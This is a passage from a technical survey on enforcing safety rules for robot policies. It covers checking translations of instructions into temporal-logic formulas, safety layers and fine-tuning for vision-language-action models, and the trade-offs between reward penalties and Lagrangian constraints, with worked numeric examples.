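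A check for wrong translations can be scored by the probability that it rates a random wrong translation as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. On STL formulas written by GPT-5.2, back-translation scored 0.63 and repeated translation scored 0.66. Both scored 0.87 on SpaTiaL formulas from a fine-tuned model. Combining the two separated right from wrong translations better than either did alone.

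Wang and colleagues' program accepts a formula only if its combined score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they use n instructions with known translations and require

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration instructions and α = 0.05, at most four wrong formulas may pass the threshold. The expected share of new instructions that lead to an accepted wrong formula is then at most 5%, if the new instructions statistically resemble the calibration set. That 5% is a share of all instructions, so if the program accepts only half of them, up to 10% of the accepted formulas could be wrong.

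*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a formula one operator or predicate at a time. When the language model is unsure of the next piece, a second model narrows down the options, and if several remain, the user chooses. For example, where a translator might drop "until", the user could be shown both "until" and "eventually". The paper reports success rates as high as 99%, with users intervening in as few as 0.378% of cases. In one comparison, the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The statistical guarantee again assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

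Engineers can also test a formula on runs they already know to be correct or incorrect. The run in which the arm lifts the jar before closing it exposes the missing "until", because the faulty formula accepts it. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that scores simulated runs against STL formulas. The robustness scores help researchers choose which runs to watch when there are hundreds, too many to view them all. An engineer checking a formula could start with the runs that barely pass. Testing reveals a mistake only if someone thinks of the relevant failure or a simulator produces it, so the missing "until" would go unnoticed if the arm closed the jar first in every run.

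Checking a rule by reading its formula can be unreliable. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL rules would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, their answers were right only 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Experts can also misread temporal logic, and *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines common misconceptions about LTL. Siu and colleagues recommend better training and clearer presentation of specifications, and they want researchers to test these improvements before claiming that people can interpret the formulas.

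## Rules added to pretrained robot policies

STeP uses one program to write a formula and a separate controller to move the arm. In a VLA such as SmolVLA, a single pretrained network covers every step from instruction to command. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder converts each image into lists of numbers, a large language model combines these with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands. Some decoders choose each component of a command from a fixed set of values, much as a language model chooses its next word. Others use *flow matching*, which gradually transforms random noise into a command. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

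Exact verification is infeasible for such a policy. To prove that a VLA never lifts an open jar, a program would have to work out the policy's action for every image the camera could produce, and then predict the images that follow. Exact safe-set computation already fails for the joints of an arm, and the problem is much larger for a VLA. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, has 7 billion parameters. No formula picks out exactly the images that show an open jar, either. According to Li and colleagues, it remains an open challenge for VLAs to prove even the weaker property that small changes to the input won't change the output. Researchers therefore add rules by training the policy further or by changing its actions at run time.

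### A policy with a formula as input

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a VLA an STL formula as a third input, alongside the images and the instruction. The aim is a single policy that can follow a different rule on each run without retraining. They built it on π0.5, the stronger of the two VLAs in the comparison with STeP, and tested it on a simulated quadcopter that flew to targets in a set order through ten warehouses. Their experiments didn't include an arm.

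A program turns the formula into a graph. For `G[0,50] z ≥ 2`, which requires the drone to stay at least 2 m up for 50 time steps, one node holds "always" and its time limits, and another holds the comparison, the signal `z` and the threshold 2. An encoder passes information from each node to the operator above it, then averages over the nodes to get one list of numbers for the whole formula.

At first these numbers have nothing to do with what the formula means. The researchers therefore train the encoder on pairs of recorded flights and formulas. For each pair, a program calculates the robustness ρ, and the encoder learns, together with two helper networks, to predict

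tanh(ρ/c)

where c is a scaling constant and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Take a flight whose lowest altitude is 1.5 m, and let c be 1. With a threshold of 2 m, the robustness is −0.5 and the target is −0.46. With a threshold of 1 m, the target is +0.46. The flight is the same in both pairs, so the networks can get both right only if the encoding of the formula reflects the threshold.

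The researchers then discard the helper networks and feed the encoder's output into the VLA. After the first stage of fine-tuning, 61.7% of runs with the pretrained encoder satisfied formulas from the training set, compared with 46.7% when the encoder started from random values.

### Fine-tuning on flights that obey and break the rule

The first stage of fine-tuning is imitation. Wang and colleagues generated formulas from templates and used a monitor to find recorded flights that satisfied each one. From the resulting 8,886 examples, the VLA learned to reproduce a flight's actions when given the matching formula. Like ACQL's relabelling of missed goals, the method creates new training examples from existing runs by changing the goal each run is judged against.

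Imitation gives the policy no examples of what to avoid, so the second stage uses 13,494 pairs of flights. The flights in each pair have the same instruction, formula and warehouse and similar starting points, but one clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly violates it. *Preference optimisation* makes the actions of the satisfying flight more likely relative to those of the violating flight.

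Exact probabilities are expensive to compute for a flow-matching policy, so the researchers use the imitation loss instead, which is lower when the policy reproduces the actions more closely. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from the first stage and calculate

preference = fall in loss on the satisfying flight − fall in loss on the violating flight

Training moves this number towards a fixed positive target. The table shows how two different updates can give the same preference.

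| Policy | Loss on satisfying flight | Loss on violating flight | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Update A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.05 − (−0.10) = 0.15 |
| Update B | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.15 |

Update B makes the policy worse at reproducing the satisfying flight, but even worse at reproducing the violating one. To discourage such updates, Wang and colleagues add a penalty whenever the loss on the satisfying flight rises above the frozen copy's. In update B, it is 0.05 higher. They also average each loss over several parts of the flight, because a single action rarely decides whether the flight satisfies its formula.

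### Results on unfamiliar formulas

The team tested the policy on formulas from training, on formulas with the same structures but new thresholds and time limits, and on formulas with new structures. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, then the percentage that completed the navigation task.

| Policy | Training formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
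| VLA without the formula | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| Imitation only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus robustness term | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| Same, with the term doubled | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Logic-VLA satisfied the formula at a rate 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points higher than the VLA that never received it, and lost at most 1.8 points of task success. Adding smoothed robustness to the training objective raised satisfaction almost as much but greatly reduced task success. That objective rewards the drone for going further beyond a threshold even after it has satisfied the formula.

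The gain over the baseline overstates the encoder's contribution, because the baseline VLA was not given the formula and could satisfy it only by luck, although it did so in about half the runs. In a fairer comparison, the VLA received the same two-stage training, with the formula written into its instruction. That version reached 70.1% on new numbers, only 4.7 points below Logic-VLA.

The unfamiliar formulas were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. The "new structures" came from three templates built with the same operators, and every predicate compared one coordinate of the drone's position with a constant. The simulator moved the drone by updating its position directly, so the test provides little evidence about a drone that drifts off its path. There was no physical trial.

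Between 18 and 25% of runs broke the rule, so conditioning on a formula does not guarantee that the drone obeys it. Nothing in the system checks an action before the drone performs it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many runs both obeyed the rule and completed the task, but for the training formulas, the separate rates for each imply that between 71 and 82% did both.

### Removing actions at run time

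Yüksel and Aksaray leave the pretrained policy as it is and change the probabilities of its actions at every step. Let π₀ be the policy's distribution over a finite list of actions. Their program looks for the distribution π that solves

minimise Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) subject to π(a) = 0 for every action a that fails the check

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from π₀. An action passes the check if the robot can perform it and still satisfy the formula afterwards. The solution deletes the failing actions and scales up the rest:

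| Action | Pretrained policy | Check | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | 0.60 | fails | 0 |
| left | 0.30 | passes | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 |
| right | 0.10 | passes | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 |

Left is three times as likely as right, as it was in the pretrained policy. This is the masking that Krasowski and colleagues describe, applied to a policy that someone else trained.

The hard part is checking each action, which requires a model of the robot's motion and a second policy designed only to satisfy the formula. The program simulates the action followed by the second policy up to the formula's last deadline, then calculates the robustness of the whole run, including the part the robot has already completed. The action passes if the robustness is positive. The second policy has the same role as the reserve braking manoeuvre in Thumm and Althoff's arm. If the pretrained policy finishes its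 task early, the second policy takes over to satisfy the rest of the formula.

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the run satisfies the formula if the model is exact and the second policy could satisfy the formula from the starting state. Under these conditions, the second policy's choice passes the check at every step, so the robot always has at least one action it can take. If the model is inexact, every action may eventually fail the check, and the robot then follows the second policy without a guarantee.

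They tested this with three pretrained navigation policies on a simulated Stretch robot in a house. The instruction was to find a laptop, and the formula required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps while staying out of forbidden ones. They trained one version of the second policy with a reward based on funnels (bounds that tighten over time) and another with the TGPO algorithm. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

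| Pretrained policy | Unmodified | Funnel policy for the check | TGPO policy for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

All 1,200 runs with the check satisfied the formula, and none of the unmodified runs did. The unmodified runs' failure is unsurprising, since a robot looking for a laptop has no reason to visit three regions. The theorem predicts the checked runs' perfect result when the model matches the simulator, but the researchers didn't test a mismatch or a physical robot.

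A robot arm would also need a different way to list its actions. The Stretch robot chose among a few fixed movements, such as moving 0.2 m ahead or turning 30 degrees. If an arm's command had seven components with only ten possible values each, the program would have to simulate 10 million combinations at every step.

### Training against a measure of danger

Other methods replace the temporal-logic formula with a number that measures danger at each moment. SafeVLA (2025), a common baseline in later work, treats fine-tuning a vision-language-action model as a constrained Markov decision process and handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, so it too allows occasional violations.

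*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a critic that, like ACQL's Q_c, estimates the worst future safety margin. When the estimate is above a small threshold, training adjusts the policy only to increase task reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and shifts the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The critic is used only during training, so the finished policy runs without a shield.

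The critic needs a safety margin for every image. To supply it, a vision-language model answers questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. A program converts the weighted sum of the answers into a margin. It calibrates the conversion with one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened, so nobody has to label individual images. However, a danger that the questions leave out won't affect the margin.

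All five tests took place in simulation. "Safe success" means that the robot reached its goal without a violation.

| Test | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
| TurtleBot navigation | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| Household navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Household fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
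| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA cuts cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA. Their figures give 47% if each test counts equally and 55% if the costs are summed first. Cost still fell in every test, and the reported 13-point gain in safe success is correct. On the arm, 55% of runs still missed the goal or broke a constraint. Tayal and Nambi list trials on physical robots as a next step.

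### A barrier around one obstacle

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, correct the VLA's actions with a control barrier function, so the policy needs no further training. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model uses the image and the instruction to name the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate its surface in space.
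3. A program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the measured points. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper assembly.
4. At each step, the program makes the smallest change to the VLA's action that satisfies the barrier condition for the distance between the ellipsoids.

The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper assembly never hits the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and both ellipsoids enclose the real shapes. But to remove stray measurements, their program discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre. If those points include the handle of a mug, the ellipsoid may not cover it, and then the proof does not apply. The barrier also doesn't account for the arm's elbow or any obstacle except the chosen one.

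Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 runs that they created by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. With control over both position and orientation, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% for π0.5 alone to 68.9%. The paper's "over 50%" improvement is therefore in percentage points. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5% overall but fell from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks. The arm still collided in almost a third of runs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to perception errors and unprotected links. They also ran AEGIS on a physical Franka arm but present those results in a video, without success rates.

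*SafeDojo* (2026) tests AEGIS and SafeVLA again, on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. It also introduces a method that trains the VLA inside a model that predicts video. For each proposed sequence of actions, the model generates the images that should follow. One network uses these images to predict whether the task succeeds, and another predicts the chance of touching an obstacle. A Lagrange multiplier sets the balance between task success and collision risk. The arm can make its mistakes in predicted video, but the networks first had to learn from 750 simulated collision runs for each group of tasks.

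These are the rates of safe success on SafeLIBERO:

| Method | Obstacle near the target | Obstacle on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned OpenVLA | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| With AEGIS added | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% |

AEGIS made this policy worse. Its corrections may have moved the arm to positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA can behave erratically, a problem Hu and colleagues noticed themselves. The policy had also already learned from collision-free runs, so it may have had less to gain. An engineer therefore can't assume that a barrier layer will help every VLA.

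SafeDojo leads SafeVLA by 8.25 points when obstacles are near the target, as in training, but by only about one run in 800 when obstacles are on the path. On a physical Franka robot, it completed 76% of runs across five tasks and 70% without a collision, the best averages of the methods compared, though the number of trials was modest.

### Which methods could enforce the jar rule?

None of these experiments included `¬lifted W lid_on`, but one came close. Yüksel and Aksaray told their robot to find an alarm clock under a formula that contained

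`¬charger U[0,150] stove`

so the robot had to check the stove before docking at its charger. In the run they show, it went to the stove, then the charger, and then found the clock. Replacing `charger` with `lifted` and `stove` with `lid_on` gives a jar rule with a deadline. The second policy would then have to be able to close the jar. With weak until and no deadline, the second policy could simply stop the arm while the jar is on the table. The program would still need a model that predicts which movements lift the jar.

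Logic-VLA's encoder has no node for "until". On a finite run, the jar rule is equivalent to a list of clauses, one per step, each requiring that the jar is down at that step or that the lid has been on at that step or earlier. The encoder can represent each clause, but ten seconds at ten steps per second would need about 100 of them, in a structure unlike the templates used in training. The stricter rule `G (lifted → lid_on)` is short enough to fit. Either version would require training on runs with jars and lids, because the current predicates cover only the drone's position.

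The difficulty for SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo is that some rules require memory. A vision-language model can probably recognise an open jar in the air, which is enough to check the stricter rule. Under weak until, however, the same image is acceptable if the lid was on earlier. Training the policy on product states, with a monitor supplying the cost or margin, would remove this difficulty, but the policy could still break the rule.

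AEGIS protects a region of space but does not track the order of events. The method used for the hot-dog robots, in which an automaton switches barriers on and off, could add this. While the jar automaton is in *waiting*, a barrier would keep the jar within a centimetre of the table, and the program would remove that barrier once the lid was on. Such a layer would work with any VLA whose commands the program can correct. However, if the vision system misclassified a loose lid as closed, the program would remove the barrier too early and the arm could lift the jar.

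## Reward penalties compared with constraints

A penalty is the simplest way to teach an arm a rule. Whenever the monitor reports a violation, the training program subtracts a number from the reward. This requires no model of the arm's motion and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. A constraint needs more, such as the second network in ACQL or the equations a barrier requires. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) points out that a constraint doesn't remove the design problem either, because the engineer still has to write a cost function and choose a limit.

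*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) states that constrained learners usually estimate future costs separately from rewards and must visit unsafe states to learn those estimates. An ordinary penalty has the same drawback, since the arm receives it only after breaking the rule.

### Three routes to a shelf

Suppose an arm can carry a cup to a shelf by three routes, which pass a glass at different distances. Each completed run earns a reward of 10, and the program subtracts a penalty P for each run that breaks the rule about the glass. A run can break the rule and still finish.

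| Route | Runs completed | Runs that break the rule | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 6 |
| B | 85% | 5% | 8.5 − 0.05P |
| C | 95% | 30% | 9.5 − 0.3P |

Routes B and C have equal returns when 9.5 − 0.3P = 8.5 − 0.05P, which gives P = 4. Routes A and B have equal returns when 8.5 − 0.05P = 6, which gives P = 50. C is therefore best for penalties below 4, B from 4 to 50, and A above 50.

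The thresholds depend on how often each route succeeds and fails, which the engineer usually doesn't know before training. They also depend on the rest of the reward. If the engineer doubles the completion reward to 20, the thresholds double to 8 and 100. With a penalty of 60, the arm then switches from route A to route B and breaks the rule in 5% of runs.

### Setting a limit instead

A constraint lets the engineer specify the acceptable violation rate directly. With a limit of 10%, route B alone leaves some of the allowance unused, and route C exceeds it. The best policy picks B at random in 80% of runs and C in the other 20%:

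- violations: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%
- completions: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 95% = 87%

Doubling the completion reward doesn't change this choice.

*Lagrangian duality* connects the limit to a penalty. With a cost of 1 for each violating run and a limit of 0.1, the Lagrangian is

return − λ · (violation rate − 0.1)

For each λ, the value of the best route is the largest of 6 + 0.1λ (A), 8.5 + 0.05λ (B) and 9.5 − 0.2λ (C). No policy within the limit can have a return above this value, because the subtracted term is zero or negative for such a policy. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The bound is 9.5 at λ = 0, 8.7 at λ = 4 and 9 at λ = 10. Its minimum, 8.7, equals the return of the 80/20 mixture, so the duality gap is zero. If the arm had to take the same route in every run, its best return within the limit would be 8.5, with route B, and the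 gap would be 0.2.

Setting P = 4 by hand, instead of letting the multiplier adjust, wouldn't necessarily produce the mixture. At that penalty, B and C both return 8.3, so the learner could settle on C and break the rule in 30% of runs.

A Lagrangian learner matches the mixture only on average over training. If it always finds the best route for the current λ, it takes C when λ is below 4, and each update raises λ by 0.2η, where η is the step size. When λ is above 4, it takes B, and each update lowers λ by 0.05η. The learner therefore spends about four updates on B for every one on C. An engineer who stops training at a random update and keeps only the latest policy has roughly a one-in-five chance of getting route C.

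Even the correct mixture breaks the rule in one run out of ten, because the limit applies to an average. If the limit is zero, only route A qualifies, because costs can't be negative and so an average cost of zero means that the probability of a violation is zero. The Lagrangian bound for this limit falls to 6 at λ = 50 and stays there, so every penalty above 50 gives the same answer as forbidding violations.

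A fixed penalty can also select a route when no route meets a zero limit. If route A broke the rule in 1% of runs, none of the three routes would meet the limit and the multiplier would keep growing, but a fixed penalty above 62.5 would still select A.

### How large the penalty has to be

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, for deterministic systems under mild assumptions, some finite penalty for failure always makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever possible and makes it the best of the safe controllers. Any larger penalty also works, but the smallest sufficient one is often impossible to compute.

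Uncertain outcomes make the required penalty harder to bound. To make A better than B, the penalty must exceed B's extra reward divided by its extra risk, which is 2.5/0.05 = 50. If B broke the rule only once in 10,000 runs, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5/0.0001 = 25,000. In a deterministic system, a fixed policy either breaks the rule from a given starting state or doesn't, so its risk from that state is either 0 or 1.

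For uncertain outcomes, Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a penalty of

(highest reward − lowest reward) · D / C

D is the largest average run length, in steps, under any policy. C is the *controllability*, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a largest difference in this chance across all starting states, and C is the smallest of these values over all pairs. For a single choice between routes A and B, with rewards from 0 to 10, the formula gives 10 × 1/0.05 = 200.

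This is four times the penalty the example needs, because the formula has to cover every way of assigning rewards within that range. The theorem also states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This is too strong, since a penalty of 100 already makes A better than B. In the paper, a safe policy is one with the lowest achievable probability of violation, which may be above zero.

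Massiani and colleagues warn that choosing a very large penalty to be certain it is sufficient can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reports that, on a simulated running robot, a larger penalty for each safety intervention made the final policy safer but lowered its return.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the learner estimate the penalty for entering unsafe states during training. Their program tracks the highest and lowest values the learner has predicted for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. If the robot keeps entering unsafe states, the predictions spread further apart and the penalty grows. They report that this produced safer policies than constrained methods in simulated navigation, but they didn't test it on an arm.

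### Shaping that leaves the best route unchanged

If an arm earned a point each time its gripper left a hot zone, it could collect points by going in and out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of reward shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and each move from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

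where γ is the discount factor. This never changes which policy is optimal, and so it can't make an unsafe optimum safe.

To see why, let Φ be −8 inside the hot zone and 0 outside, with γ = 1:

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| outside to inside | −8 − 0 = −8 |
| inside to inside | −8 − (−8) = 0 |
| inside to outside | 0 − (−8) = 8 |

The arm receives a shaping reward of −8 when it enters the zone and +8 when it leaves. If the run ends inside the zone, the arm receives the +8 at the end, because the final state has a potential of zero by convention. In general, all the intermediate potentials cancel, and the shaping rewards of a run add up to −Φ(first state) whatever the arm does. The three routes begin in the same state, so shaping changes their returns by the same amount. With no other penalty, C remains the best route.

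Defining the potential on product states doesn't help. If the automaton state *violated* had a potential of −8, the arm would lose 8 units of reward when it broke the rule and gain 8 when the run ended. Removing that final gain leaves an ordinary penalty, and the theorem no longer applies.

Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. In safety training, however, the engineer often wants the optimal policy to change. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* says that penalties have the advantage of being able to preserve the original optimal policy, but this helps only if that policy was already safe.

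Potential-based shaping can still affect how an arm learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. A low potential in the hot zone could therefore make the arm avoid that zone early in training, but the arm would go there later if the best route led through it. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning uses direct shaping terms, which do not preserve the optimal policy.

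### Rules that samples alone can't guarantee

Choosing a good penalty requires information about the environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a related limit on learning from LTL formulas. The paper calls a formula learnable if some algorithm can, in every environment, find a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The algorithm may fail with probability at most δ, and the number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

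The proof uses two environments that a learner can't easily tell apart. In a version for a robot arm, the arm can grip a jar in two ways, and the rule is `G ¬dropped`, meaning the jar must never be dropped. Each attempt with the good grip has a small probability p of locking the jar into a rack, where it stays safe forever, while each attempt with the bad grip has the same probability of dropping it. Otherwise nothing happens, and the arm tries again.

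On an endless run, the good grip satisfies the rule with probability 1, while the bad grip eventually drops the jar. After N practice attempts, the arm has seen a locked or dropped jar with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is 1,000, this is about 0.1%, so the arm usually has to guess. Yang and colleagues show that learning requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that means at least 161 attempts if p is 0.01, and about 16,100 if p is 0.0001. Any number of attempts the engineer chooses will be too few if p is small enough. The same argument applies to `F in_rack`.

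The only learnable formulas are those whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "don't drop the jar in the first 200 attempts". Suppose a bad grip drops the jar with probability p on each attempt. If p is one in a million, the bad grip drops the jar in only about 0.02% of 200-attempt runs, so choosing it by mistake does little harm. If p is large enough to matter, the robot can detect it through practice. On endless runs, the jar rule `¬lifted W lid_on` is not learnable in this sense, because a violation can happen at any time. Most robot experiments end each run after a fixed number of steps, so the negative result doesn't apply to them, although they may still need many samples.

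The theorem also implies that no fixed translation from formulas to discounted rewards can guarantee, in every environment, that a near-optimal policy for the reward is near-optimal for the formula. Algorithms with finite-sample guarantees exist for discounted rewards, so such a translation would make every formula learnable, which the theorem rules out. Some translations do produce the best policy for the formula if a parameter such as the discount factor is set correctly, but Yang and colleagues note that the correct value depends on the environment's transition probabilities. The engineer choosing a penalty for the three routes has the same problem.

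Constrained learning doesn't avoid this limit, because the theorem covers any algorithm that learns only from samples. A shield can avoid it because its designer supplies a model. Yang and colleagues suggest four options:

- use a formula that a fixed number of steps can settle
- accept the best guarantee that the available samples allow, which may be worthless
- assume something about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability
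- replace LTL with a similar but less demanding objective

They put reward machines and the truncated LTL of the Baxter experiment in the last group, and leave open whether these are learnable.

### Comparisons on arms and hands

In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2020) trained a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm to move as fast as possible within its joint limits. Before each decision, their program calculates the range of accelerations that keeps the arm within its limits now and later. It then rescales the policy's output to this range, which rules out unsafe choices.

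They compared this with two penalties. The "hard" penalty sets the reward to zero when a joint exceeds its position or velocity limit. The "soft" penalty reduces the reward gradually once the position or velocity passes 50% of its limit. The table shows results from 1,000 runs of each trained policy and gives the highest position and velocity as multiples of their limits.

| Decisions per second | Method | Average velocity | Runs with a violation | Highest position | Highest velocity |
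|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe range | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Safe range | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The constrained arm was faster and safer, but neither penalty was a strong alternative. The hard penalty apparently takes away only the reward the arm would have earned at the moment of the violation, which is like choosing a very small P. The soft penalty discourages fast movements that the rule allows, although the whole task is to move fast. A large deduction for actual violations might have worked better than either.

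*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) tested the penalty under more favourable conditions. In its simulated manipulation tasks, an arm had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. The system trains one policy for the task and another for recovery. A safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future violation, checks each proposed action. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the recovery policy acts instead.

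The baselines included a fixed reward penalty and several Lagrangian methods. The researchers tuned the weights of both heavily and found the results sensitive to them. The best version of Recovery RL, in which the recovery policy plans with a learned model of motion, clearly outperformed all the baselines on the block tasks. A version without that model did much worse. Recovery RL didn't eliminate violations, and in most tasks the recovery policy was usually already in control when one occurred.

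The penalty learner still had a disadvantage, because Recovery RL and the Lagrangian methods began with a safety critic trained on recorded violations, including 20,000 steps for the basic block task. The penalty learner had no critic and none of this data. A fairer test would have added the recorded violations to its training data, with the penalty included in their rewards. Thananjeyan and colleagues say they included the penalty method because it was surprisingly effective for something so simple.

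Their measure of success also combines safety and completion in a way that can hide large differences:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

An arm with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 500 successes and 49 violations scores about 10. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore also report the two counts separately. On the basic block task, Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than any baseline. It also beat an unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian one, in three training runs each, on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

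*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) shows that constraints need tuning too. A simulated robot hand had to stay within a boundary as it approached an object. When the cost of each violation and the cost limit were raised by the same factor, the policy took longer to train, even though the permitted number of violations stayed the same and the problem was mathematically unchanged. The constrained learner had a lower average cost than an unconstrained one, but that comparison doesn't show how it would have done against a learner trained with a reward penalty.

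A penalty can also work alongside another safeguard. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020), a fail-safe mechanism let a robot explore random actions without supervision. Adding a penalty for violating the safety limits to the reward made learning faster and training safer.

### Did the penalties get a fair trial?

Researchers often tune the method they propose more carefully than the one they compare it with. Manganaris and colleagues tuned the cost limit in a variant of their own algorithm but took their baseline's penalty of 1,000 from that method's existing code. The hot-dog experiment compared barriers with only one form of penalty, which also ended the episode. The bias can favour penalties too. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who argue for penalties, tuned the cost limit of their constrained baselines, but on tasks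 they had modified so that every collision ended the run.

Three comparisons without robot arms varied the penalty more systematically:

- *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) chose the best of several shaped rewards. The learner still broke its constraints, while a layer that corrected unsafe actions prevented every violation.
- *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) tried several penalty sizes against a constrained learner, which broke fewer rules.
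- *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) varied both a penalty for violations and a penalty for corrected actions. Larger values reduced violations, but every policy still broke the constraints when it ran without its safety filter.

Given these results, poor tuning probably doesn't explain all the violations by penalty-trained policies. The results strongly support methods that check or correct each action. They offer weaker support for Lagrangian methods, which also learn from violations and allow some to continue. For robot arms, the evidence that a learned constraint works better than a well-tuned penalty comes mainly from Recovery RL, where the penalty learner had less data.

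A fairer test would give both methods the same data, train each with a range of penalties or limits, and compare their completion rates at equal violation rates. With the three routes, such a test would favour the constrained learner at a limit of 10%, where it could complete 87% of runs, compared with 85% for the best single route within that limit. At a limit of zero, neither method could do better than route A.

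## How obeying a rule affects task completion

In the three-route example, the arm completed the fewest runs on the only route that never broke the rule. When an arm completes fewer tasks after an engineer adds a rule, the cause may be the rule itself, the margin around it, the program that enforces it or the way the arm learned, and each needs a different fix.

Suppose a gripper 12 cm wide has to fetch a bowl from the back of a shelf. A glass stands on each side of the way in, and another shelf blocks any approach from above. The rule is that the gripper must never touch a glass:

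`G ¬touch_glass`

### Why the gripper doesn't reach the bowl

If the glasses are 11 cm apart, every path to the bowl breaks the rule. An engineer can test for this by asking a planner for a path that satisfies the rule with no extra margin. If the planner searches its whole model and finds nothing, the rule and the task conflict in that model. If the planner only samples paths, a failed search is weaker evidence of a conflict. Tumova and colleagues list three reasons a program may find no strategy: the specification is impossible to satisfy, the model is too conservative, or the method misses solutions that exist. The remedies they cite include revising the formula and giving the robot a new skill, which here could be pulling the bowl out with a narrow hook.

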